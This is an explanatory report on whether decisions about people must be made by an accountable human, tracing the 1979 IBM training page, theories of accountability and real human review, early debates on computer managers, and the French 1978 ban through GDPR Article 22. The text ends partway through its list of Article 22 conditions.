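# Must an accountable human make the decision? The principle from early computing to AI agents

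## What makes a decision accountable

Banks, employers, insurers and government offices use software to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that staff then sign. Under a widely held principle, a human who can answer for such a decision must make it. The principle's best-known form, from a 1979 IBM training page, is that a computer cannot be accountable and so must never make a management decision. Lawmakers and companies have since written many other versions, which differ in what the human must do. Some require little more than a signature.

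Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan to repair a roof. The bank's software finds five months without a salary in her account history, when she was on parental leave, and recommends refusing the loan. A clerk opens her file, sees a low score and clicks to approve the refusal. When she rings to ask why the bank turned her down, it is unclear who should answer. The clerk knows only the score, the head of lending chose the software but never saw her file, and the firm that built the scoring model has never heard of her.

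A loan officer working without software might also have refused the applicant. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, acknowledges that human advisers make mistakes and hold prejudices, and adds that software often repeats those prejudices because it draws on their past decisions. But an adviser can consider a fact that nobody planned for, while a program can process only the kinds of input it was designed to accept. If the form has no field for parental leave, the program can't take her explanation into account.

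### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The person responsible for a decision is whoever deserves the credit or blame for it, whether or not anyone asks them to explain it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it can fall on a person or company that did not make the decision.

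In the loan case, these can fall on three different parties. The bank may owe the woman compensation even if every employee followed the rules. The modeller who left parental leave out of the data may deserve most of the blame but may never be asked to explain the omission. The clerk may have to explain the refusal to a supervisor and lose a bonus over it, while deserving very little blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only at who must pay hides a good deal. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. A bank that settles a complaint with a cheque and a confidentiality clause has compensated the customer without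 answering for its decision.

### An actor and a forum

Much recent writing on algorithms borrows its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a political scientist who was writing about European Union institutions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be the actor's boss, but it can also be a court, a parliament, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist.

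The definition excludes publishing information and consulting people beforehand, though both are often treated as accountability. Nobody in particular has to scrutinise published information, and consultation comes before the decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars disagree about whether a relation without any possible penalty should count. Bovens thinks it should not, because the possibility of a penalty, even one the forum never imposes, separates answering for something from merely talking about it. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Bad publicity and a forum's power to block the decision also count as consequences.

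In the loan case, the bank is the actor. The woman on the phone can ask questions, but she can do little if the answers are poor, so she needs a forum with more authority, such as a financial ombudsman or a court. A letter that lists her score and the factors behind it gives her transparency, while a call handler who reads out that she "did not meet our lending criteria" gives her less. The bank becomes accountable when an ombudsman can require it to say why five months without a salary counted against her, reject the reason, and get the refusal reopened. This only works if somebody at the bank can find the reason.

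The ombudsman also has to decide whom to question. Bovens describes four approaches. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last approach the fairest, but it requires knowing who contributed what. Treating the bank as a single actor does not, so a bank can be accountable for a refusal that no employee thought about, if it can give reasons and face consequences for bad ones.

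### How machines strain the relation

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. She later joined Cooper and colleagues in revisiting those barriers for machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote.

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that none of them clearly caused the harm. A large company trains a general language model such as BERT, a smaller firm adapts it, and a third puts it to a use that neither of the others had in mind.
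- Bugs: people treat errors as a natural hazard of computing. If a skin-cancer detector promises 94 per cent accuracy and delivers it, its developers can say that they expected every missed tumour.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, or the mathematics. When critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe, the company replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool looked fine.
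- Ownership without liability: companies claim strong rights over their software and disclaim the harm it does. Some vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

The woman with the leaking roof could encounter all four in one phone call. She might be told that several teams worked on the model, that no model is perfect, that the system made the assessment, and that the formula is confidential.

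Cooper and colleagues attribute the barriers to the way companies produce and sell software, not to software itself. As evidence, they point out that many computer scientists worked to reduce discriminatory results from machine learning when they could have dismissed them as unavoidable. The paper also recommends strict liability, under which a victim gets compensation without having to prove fault, which shifts the cost of bad luck to whoever was best placed to prevent it. That would help victims financially, but it would not by itself oblige the bank to tell anyone why it refused the loan.

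Nissenbaum's barriers mostly make it hard to identify a culprit who exists, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be no culprit to find. He starts from the premise that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. This works well enough with ordinary objects. You are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, and the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

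Matthias then imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The people running the building did not control what the lift did either. This is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems fairly to blame. Matthias does not think society could realistically give such machines up.

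*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the argument, maintaining that autonomous systems need not open a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Even if there is a gap in blame, there need not be one in accountability. The tower's owner could not have foreseen that half hour, but can still explain why the building has a learning lift, what manual override it had, and what will change.

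The obvious remedy is to have a human check every output. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, arguing that if an expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines. This is slightly overstated, because checking a file usually takes less work than preparing one. But the more carefully the clerk checks, the less money the software saves, so a bank that bought it to cut costs has a lasting incentive to keep the checks superficial.

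When it is unclear who is to blame, people tend to blame someone anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Her recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Yet the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. The driver may have been watching a video at the time, and so was not clearly innocent, but the blame was badly out of proportion to the driver's control over the car.

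The human operator does not always get the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Nobody will spend months investigating the loan case, and the clerk's name is on the file.

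### Three readings of the principle

Companies and regulators often describe the human's role with a metaphor. A human in the loop approves each decision, while a human on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), being on the loop usually means in practice that someone could intervene but does not have to. The paper also finds typical definitions of "human in the loop" so vague that they are practically meaningless. Some of the vagueness comes from the principle itself, which people use to mean at least three things.

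- A ban: machines may not decide at all. Software can supply figures, but a person has to form the judgement.
- Approval: a human must approve each decision, whatever proposed it.
- Answerability: some person or organisation must answer for the result, however it came about.

A procedure can satisfy one reading of the principle and fail another. The clerk's click satisfies approval, but it satisfies the ban only nominally, and it fails answerability if nobody at the bank can say why the five months mattered. Suppose a second bank lets software refuse loans with no human involved, but gives specific reasons, submits to an ombudsman and compensates customers for its mistakes. That bank breaks the ban and skips approval, but its customers can still get an answer. If a third bank had an officer decide every case by hand and never explained anything, it would respect the ban but fail any test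 of answerability.

The old argument that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot answer for them depends on an unstated assumption that only the maker of a decision can answer for it. But organisations routinely answer for things their individual members did not decide. The argument is right, though, that an organisation needs someone who can work out why the decision went as it did.

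### Five conditions of real review

When a rule relies on human approval, its effect depends on what the approver does. In nominal review, or rubber-stamping, the approver almost never examines or changes what the machine proposed. Lawyers and researchers have each tried to define how this differs from genuine review.

The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection, set out a well-known legal test for human oversight. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

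*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works if and only if the overseer has the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. How much power and knowledge the overseer needs depends on the context.

The following five conditions combine the legal test with the research. No single source lists them together. This report uses them to assess every case below.

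- Authority: the reviewer can change the result. A sign that it is missing is a clerk who can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a manager's permission to reverse it.
- Information: the reviewer sees the evidence and the grounds for the proposal, and knows enough to judge them. It is missing if the screen shows a score and two buttons.
- Time: the reviewer can read the file and think about it. It is missing if the daily quota leaves a few seconds per case.
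- Actual use of the power to overrule: reviewers sometimes say no. It is missing if thousands of proposals go through and not one changes.
- Consequences for the reviewer or the organisation: a careless approval costs somebody something. It is missing if the bank loses nothing when an ombudsman overturns a refusal, or if the only clerks who hear from their manager are the slow ones.

Time is a separate requirement because a person can have every formal power and still stop paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising software that keeps asking for permission go on approving but stop looking closely. Even an alert reviewer may lean towards the machine's answer, a tendency known as automation bias. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that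 a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence even while the operator formally keeps the final decision.

The overruling rate is the easiest of the five to measure, and Wilson and colleagues want surveys of how often reviewers override the machine. A low rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a good model needs few corrections. If clerks reverse one refusal in a thousand and the ombudsman reverses one in three of those that reach it, the clerks are probably not reviewing much, though people with strong cases are also more likely to complain.

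Outsiders cannot observe whether someone intends to do the job properly, so accountability relies on consequences instead. Consequences are also the condition most likely to do harm without the others. If the bank gives the clerk only a score, two buttons and forty seconds, then disciplines the clerk for the refused loan, it has built what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The scoring model will still score the next parent the same way.

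## The IBM training page of 1979 and the early debate on computers as managers

The IBM training page is a single sheet of paper that reads "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..." People often quote it as IBM's official view, although there is little evidence of where it came from.

### Where the page came from

No original of the page seems to survive. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first went online in February 2017, in a tweet by a user called bumblebike, who said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. In December 2021 the same user wrote that a 2019 flood had destroyed the paper, and that almost nobody of the right age was left at the retirees' club to ask about it. Jonty Wareing, who also tried to trace the page, understood that someone had found it among their father's work documents.

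Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives. A member of the reference desk searched the collection several times, found nothing, and warned that there was very little information to go on. The failed search is only weak evidence against the page, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

The photograph itself is better evidence. According to Metabunk, a forum where people check doubtful claims, it shows a hole-punched document on somebody's knees, with more text faintly visible through the paper. Readers have transcribed parts of that text, which is titled "The Computer Mandate". It lists the computer's authority (whatever its social environment grants it), its responsibility (to perform as the programmer directed) and its accountability ("none whatsoever"). Another line, partly illegible, apparently describes a mandate with too little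 accountability as a "form of suicide". A list of "travesties" includes the company as ogre, the customer as employee, the computer as manager and the computer as god.

The sheet is probably a real training document, since a forger is unlikely to have gone to so much trouble. But its date and link to IBM come mostly from one user's account, and no evidence shows who wrote it, how many trainees saw it or whether senior managers agreed with it. Later descriptions also differ. Werdmuller (2024), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, calls it a slide, while a 2025 IBM article attributes it to a training manual. The safest claim is that somebody teaching at IBM around 1979 probably used it.

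The faint text also helps explain what the two sentences mean. The apparent point of the lesson on mandates is that authority, responsibility and accountability should go together in any job. "Responsibility" here means only a duty to follow instructions, which is narrower than deserving credit or blame. The computer is an extreme case, because people can give it plenty of authority but cannot make it accountable. This suggests that the sentences do concern who gets into trouble after a decision, which one Metabunk member doubted. That member took them as a warning that a computer would decide too narrowly and ruin everything.

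### Forecasts of the automated manager

Business schools had been debating computers as managers since the 1950s, and France had written a related ban into law in 1978, a year before the IBM training page.

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected specialists with computers to take planning away from departmental managers, just as engineers using time-and-motion study had taken it away from factory workers. Many middle-management jobs would become more routine and lose status and pay. People would still be in charge, but there would be far fewer of them, with a small group at the top planning and controlling more than before.

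Herbert Simon, a scholar of organisations who helped to found artificial intelligence, went further. In a 1958 article that Myers quotes in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, he and his colleague Allen Newell promised to bring the computer to "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgement and intuition.

Simon explained how this might happen in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which sorted decisions by how far an organisation had worked out a procedure for them. A programmed decision, such as reordering office supplies, comes up so often that the organisation has a set way of handling it. A non-programmed decision is new, unstructured and important enough to need individual treatment. Simon's example was Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. Most decisions fall between the two. Textbooks still teach much the same distinction, and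 LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* adds that a programmed decision can be fairly complex.

A clerk who follows a manual is making programmed decisions, even without a computer. Simon argued that computers were about to change how organisations made both programmed and non-programmed decisions. Organisations had traditionally handled programmed decisions through habit and clerical routine, which data processing and mathematical models could replace. They had left non-programmed decisions to experienced people with good judgement. Simon thought this judgement was largely a selective search through possibilities, guided by rules of thumb, and that a machine could do it once researchers had studied the process and written it down.

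In the same year, Simon made his most notorious prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, points out that people usually quote it without its context. Simon was talking about what would be technically possible. He expected companies to divide the work by comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks where their advantage was greatest and leaving people the rest. People would keep some non-programmed problem solving and much face-to-face service, and would spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the daily work.

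This way of dividing the work leaves out accountability. It implies that if a machine is relatively better at choosing whom to promote, the machine should choose. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) came a little closer to the issue by predicting that, as programming problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic "and other consequences" of the change. The IBM page concerns one of those other consequences, namely that the organisation may lose the person who could have answered for the result.

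### Wiener and the checkers machine

In May 1960, *Science* published a warning from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the comforting belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers, a game for which IBM had built very effective machines. A simple program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, and changes the weights to ones that would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could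 beat the person who had written it.

Wiener worried that the programmer would no longer understand many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. People might work them out eventually, but by then it could be too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner sets it to maximise output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but lacked the information to know when. Wiener compared this to a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are.

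Of the five conditions of real review, the owner has authority but lacks information and time. He also suffers the full consequences of the mistake, but that does not prevent it. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the company's checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people have put into it. The 1979 training text reflects the same view, defining the computer's responsibility as performing what the programmer directed. This definition makes the text's case too easy, because if a program only does what somebody told it to, that person is an obvious one to question. Wiener's learning machine is a harder case because its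 programmer may not know why it made a move.

### From managing to supporting managers

The forecasts did not hold up well, and even in the early 1980s little published evidence supported Leavitt and Whisler. Others had described a more modest role for the computer. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, whom Muehlhauser quotes, predicted a partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines did the routine work needed to prepare for a decision.

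Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A framework for management information systems*, turned this sort of partnership into a plan for business computing. They kept Simon's distinction but renamed its two ends "structured" and "unstructured", partly because "programmed" suggested too much dependence on the computer. They then classified decisions by both structure and level of management, from daily operations up to long-range strategy. Stock control, for example, is structured and operational, while planning a research programme is unstructured and strategic.

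The important category was the middle one, semi-structured decisions. Simon had divided decision making into finding the problem, devising possible solutions and choosing among them. A decision was semi-structured if a procedure could handle some of these stages but not all. For example, a computer could work out the consequences of several budgets and leave the manager to choose one. Gorry and Scott Morton called systems for semi-structured and unstructured problems "decision support systems", and complained that companies had spent most of their effort on structured, operational decisions, which mattered least to senior managers.

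IBM's advertising had already promised managers something similar. Morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, traces the slogan "Machines should work. People should think." to advertisements from about 1967 in *Business Week*, *Forbes*, *Newsweek* and other magazines. Today in Science History's *IBM Quotes* gives a 1969 book as a printed source. The readers of those magazines were the people who bought computers, and they presumably preferred a machine that spared them paperwork to one that might replace them. The slogan fits well with the training page, but it doesn't show that the page was company policy, and its reasoning is different. It reserves thinking for people because they are good at it or enjoy it. That reasoning would no longer be convincing if machines learned to think well, but the argument from accountability would still apply.

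Decision support also left a practical problem unsolved. The clerk in the loan case officially uses a decision support system, but whether the software supports the decision or makes it depends on what the clerk does with the score.

### Weizenbaum on judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which he regarded as calculation that could be programmed, from choosing, which he thought required judgement and the experience of living as a human.

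Weizenbaum directed much of the book at colleagues who saw no such boundary. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his implied answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum doubted this, but his main objection was that a machine should not have a judge's job even if it could reach the same verdicts. He argued that because we had no way to make computers wise, we should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

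Weizenbaum also saw a problem with accountability in large organisations, which relied on programs that successive teams had patched and extended until nobody understood them as a whole. Officials still believed they were making policy, but in practice they had handed it to systems they could neither explain nor safely change. Nissenbaum made many of the same points two decades later, when she described "many hands" and "the computer as scapegoat" as barriers to accountability.

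Simon would have answered that "wisdom" and "judgement" are names for processes that science has not yet described. AI has since done much that people in the 1970s thought would need human judgement, so it is risky to base a ban on what machines cannot do. The two sentences on the training page avoid this risk because they would apply even to a machine that decided better than any manager.

### The argument set out

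The page leaves out a premise. With that premise supplied, the argument has three steps:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be able to be held accountable. (This is the missing premise.)
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The argument is now valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 3. The first premise was plainly true in 1979, when a mainframe could neither explain itself to a forum nor face consequences. A modern chatbot can produce an explanation on request, though it may not be the true one, and it still has no salary, licence or liberty to lose.

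The second premise is more doubtful. Many people who like the page probably only want someone to answer for each decision, and that requires the ban only if nobody can properly answer for a decision made by a machine.

It is also unclear what the trainer meant by a management decision. Reordering stationery is a decision in Simon's sense, and computers were already controlling stock by 1979, so the trainer can hardly have meant everything that managers do. In a long discussion of the page on Andy Masley's blog, one commenter guesses that the original point was that a computer should never fire anyone.

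### Can the person who delegates answer?

One Metabunk member disagreed with the page because "whoever delegated their authority to this tool is certainly accountable". This objection disputes the second premise. A head of lending who lets software refuse loans has made a choice, and an ombudsman can question it like any other.

When a manager delegates to a person, however, that person can also answer for the decision. The Blog of the APA describes how, when a human adviser refuses a loan, the applicant can ask for reasons and, if they are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. The supervisor can then ask the adviser to explain the refusal. If software refuses the loan, the questions may stop at the head of lending, who can say why the bank bought the system and how often it makes mistakes, but perhaps not why it refused this applicant.

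The person who delegates can also lose control while keeping formal authority. Wiener thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, so he suspected that clever Greek slaves in ancient times often dominated their duller Roman masters, even though the masters held legal authority.

These replies don't justify the ban, because a bank can answer for its software's decision to refuse someone if it keeps good enough records to reconstruct the refusal and can reverse it in time. The second premise is therefore false as a universal rule. But the defence of delegation holds only if the bank does this work before anything goes wrong, and it may prefer not to pay for it.

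### Is correcting the machine enough?

Andy Masley considers the page "basically incorrect". In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, he argues that people who say a computer can't be held accountable mean that nobody can punish it socially. But he sees punishment as only a means of preventing harm or improving behaviour, and a clumsy one, since many punished people carry on as before. He thinks we can do better with computers, because a company can record everything its software does, find the fault, and alter or withdraw the program. If the company treated employees like that, by operating on their brains after each mistake or killing and replacing twenty million of them because a few gave bad advice, he argues, everyone would call it monstrous.

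Masley's main example is a Waymo self-driving car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers would kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. Many drivers who hit an animal never stop, and its owner never learns who they were. A Waymo car has the brand painted on its side, so people know where to complain, and a little bad publicity can cost the company a lot of money.

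Commenters on his blog make several good replies, one of which is that punishing a corrupt manager deters other managers, while withdrawing a program has no such effect on other programs. This is true but limited, because the executives who deploy programs can still be deterred, and a correction can reach every copy of a program at once, which no punishment can do for people.

Another commenter imagines a manager called Alice who turns down every job applicant whose name begins with B. If the company fires her, outsiders can see that something has changed, but if Alice is a program, they have to take the company's word that it has fixed her. A company that never cared about the discrimination might make only a token change. The program would also never feel ashamed and change its behaviour unprompted, as a human Alice might.

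Commenters also disagreed about whether an AI can explain its decisions. One objected that an AI asked to justify itself would produce a plausible story unrelated to its actual computation. Another replied that engineers can replay a self-driving car's data to see whether it had detected the cat, which they can't do with a human driver. Both can be right about different systems. A third commenter pointed out that a lender that must give specific reasons for refusals has grounds to use a model it can interpret, whatever is possible with cars.

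The most direct reply was that the company, not the car, is accountable in the Waymo case, which seems to support the IBM page. Masley agreed that the car is not responsible and said it is a very visible sign pointing to the humans who are. He also maintained that we want accountability for the sake of quality control.

Accountability involves more than quality control. Someone who has lost a job wants to know why, and wants a chance to show that the reason was wrong, even if the next version of the software will treat other people better. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the mistake and wanting to fix it. People notice when a Waymo kills a cat, and the company loses money over it. If software wrongly denies a good employee a promotion, the employee may never find out, and the company may save money. Masley's argument is strongest for accidents and much weaker for the management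 decisions that the IBM page was about.

### Do human organisations do any better?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes what he calls accountability sinks. An organisation creates one, with or without a computer, when it hands a decision to a rulebook or procedure, so that nobody in particular makes the decision and the people it hurts cannot complain to anyone who could change it. A passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant did not write the airline's policy and cannot make exceptions to it. The passenger's complaint never reaches anyone who could learn from it.

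In an essay quoted in mathbabe's *Algorithms And Accountability Of Those Who Deploy Them* (2015), the social scientist Adam Elkus argued that critics of unaccountable algorithms should be angry at bureaucracy, since algorithms only carry out its rules and are easier to rewrite than institutions. In the 1970s, Mowshowitz noted in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* that elected officials had been copying business owners by delegating authority to professional managers, which had already moved many decisions away from the citizens they affected.

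A rulebook can't be held accountable either. If the IBM page's argument is sound, companies seemingly shouldn't let a written rule settle anything important, yet large organisations could not run without such rules. A defender could answer that whoever wrote the rule made the decision in advance, for every case the rule covers, and can be asked to defend it. But the same answer would also permit ordinary software that applies rules somebody wrote. It would exclude only programs like Wiener's checkers player, whose rules no person chose.

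Computers can still make an accountability sink worse. The gate attendant can see that a passenger is in tears, and may find a seat, call a supervisor or tell a journalist what the policy does to people. Refusing people makes human employees uncomfortable, which limits how many refusals an organisation can issue before somebody objects. One commenter on Masley's blog wrote that a computer can say no a billion times at almost no cost and will never give in, but conceded that call centres staffed almost entirely by people can be just as maddening.

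Davies's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust adding a person to the process as an easy remedy, because an attendant who cannot change anything is part of the accountability sink. It is a much weaker reason to be relaxed about removing people who can change the decision.

### IBM's return to the quotation

On 31 January 2025 IBM published *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) on its website. The article opened with the two sentences, credited to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" with no further source. Bonderud asked whether companies still need a human in the loop or can let AI decide. He answered "Maybe" to whether AI should make management decisions and "Almost certainly" to whether it would make some of them.

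Bonderud begins the discussion of accountability with a fatal crash in April 2024, when a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode struck a motorcyclist while the driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but Bonderud suggests that Tesla, the regulator and the software's creators might each bear some blame. Guy Pearce, a consultant Bonderud interviewed, warned that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Pearce would keep humans in charge of ethical questions and use AI more to judge risk, including in finance and insurance.

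Pearce thinks that how far we trust the machine should depend on the stakes. His example of a low-stakes use is a financial firm that lets AI score applicants and issue loans. The worst outcome he considers is that borrowers default and the firm has to take them to court. He does not consider applicants whom the software wrongly rejects.

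## From the French ban of 1978 to Article 22 of the GDPR

France gave people some legal protection against wrongful rejection by software before the IBM page existed. From January 1978, French law banned companies and public offices from judging a person's behaviour solely by a computer profile. The European Union later adopted this ban, rewrote it several times and added exceptions. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

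### The SAFARI scandal

The ban came out of a scandal over government files on citizens. In the early 1970s the French government was working on SAFARI, a system that would bring together everything it held on each citizen under a single identifying number. Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, remarks that the project's secrecy did nothing to calm public fears. The name added to those fears, and in March 1974 a headline in *Le Monde* linked it to a hunt for the French.

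The government gave the system a duller name, and the Prime Minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission. The government also set up a commission, which worked in public, unlike earlier groups of experts. The Commission informatique et libertés' *Rapport Tricot* (1975) described the problem as still very new, and a government bill followed in August 1976. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the bill's first article says that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties.

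The second article contained the rule on decisions. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the rule's successive versions. In the 1976 bill, it covered only courts and public administration. They could not use automated processing as the sole basis for any decision that involved assessing human behaviour.

Parliament then extended the rule to private decisions, including those made by banks and employers. It also dropped the word "sole" from the rule for courts, so that a judge could not base a decision even partly on a computer profile. But it narrowed the kind of processing covered, from any automated processing in the 1976 bill to only processing that defined a person's "profile or personality" in the 1978 Act. A program that stopped the benefits of anyone who returned a form late would arguably have broken the 1976 version but not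 the final one, because it evaluates behaviour without drawing up a profile.

### A flight from responsibility

Jacques Thyraud's 1977 parliamentary report, which Djeffal quotes, gives the reasons for the ban. Thyraud noticed that "crime coefficients" were coming into use in the United States. He feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though he accepted that human decisions were fallible too. He also feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a computer would have to interpret the law.

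Thyraud worried that people would stop answering for decisions once they could blame a computer, whereas the IBM trainer objected that the computer itself could not answer for them. Thyraud's worry would remain even if the computer were usually right.

SAFARI was a real project, but automated decisions were still a distant prospect in France, and Djeffal finds that the legislators had no specific system in mind. Few other countries thought the danger warranted a law. The early data protection laws of Hesse and West Germany did not cover automated decisions, and neither did the first international data protection treaty, the Council of Europe's 1981 convention. Because the French legislated early, they had to guess what an automated decision would look like. Their rule for companies and public offices suited decisions made by a computer alone much better than decisions made by a clerk who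 was shown a computer's score.

### What the European versions removed

The European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990. The directive eventually included a rule on automated decisions because France insisted on it, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). The table shows the rule's main versions, which Djeffal reprints.

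| Text | Decisions covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions with automated processing as their sole basis | None |
| French Act, 1978 | Administrative and private decisions with a computer profile as their sole basis; court decisions with such a profile as any part of their basis | None |
| Commission draft, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions with a computer profile as their sole basis | None |
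| Parliament's amendment, 1992 | Much the same | The person's request or consent, and certain other circumstances |
| Commission's second draft, 1992 | Adverse decisions based solely on a personality profile | Contracts; authorisation by law |
| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects, based solely on an automated evaluation of the person | Contracts; authorisation by law |
| GDPR, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | Contracts; authorisation by law; explicit consent |

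The 1990 draft copied the French rule for administrative and private decisions almost word for word, but left out the stricter rule for courts. French law had said that no such decision could be taken, while the draft told member states to give each person a right not to be subject to one. This apparently small change led to a long legal dispute. The Commission explained that people lose their influence over powerful institutions if those institutions base decisions solely on a person's "data shadow".

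The European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions were necessary and added the first exceptions, including one for consent. In return, it wanted people to be able to see and challenge "the information and arguments" behind any automated result that went against them. The Commission's second draft dropped both this right and the consent exception. Under that draft, a company could automate a decision about a contract if it gave the customer what she had asked for, or if it had suitable measures to protect her interests, including a chance to defend her point of view. The final Directive no longer required that chance and listed it only as an example of a suitable measure.

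With its second draft, in 1992, the Commission also warned that the output of increasingly sophisticated software had an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". A human decision-maker might therefore give it too much weight and so abdicate "his own responsibilities". This is automation bias, and it is close to what Thyraud had feared. But the draft mostly did not address this danger, because it applied only to decisions based *solely* on automatic processing. If the loan clerk defers to the software, the bank can say that a human made the decision.

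Article 15 of the 1995 Directive became the common European rule, but member states interpreted it differently. Thouvenin and colleagues report that Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland wrote it into national law as a prohibition, the United Kingdom as a right to object, and Italy as a mixture of the two.

When the EU was replacing the Directive, Parliament tried to close the gap. Its 2014 text required that profiling with significant effects not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and that it include a human assessment with an explanation. This would have covered a clerk who nearly always follows the score, but negotiators later dropped "predominantly".

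### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. In 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the EU's 2016 text, the article applies only if three conditions are all met.

- There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in its preamble, adds that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
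- The decision is solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved.
- It has a legal effect on the person, such as the loss of an entitlement, or affects her to a similar degree. A refused loan usually qualifies. Regulators think that most targeted advertising does not.

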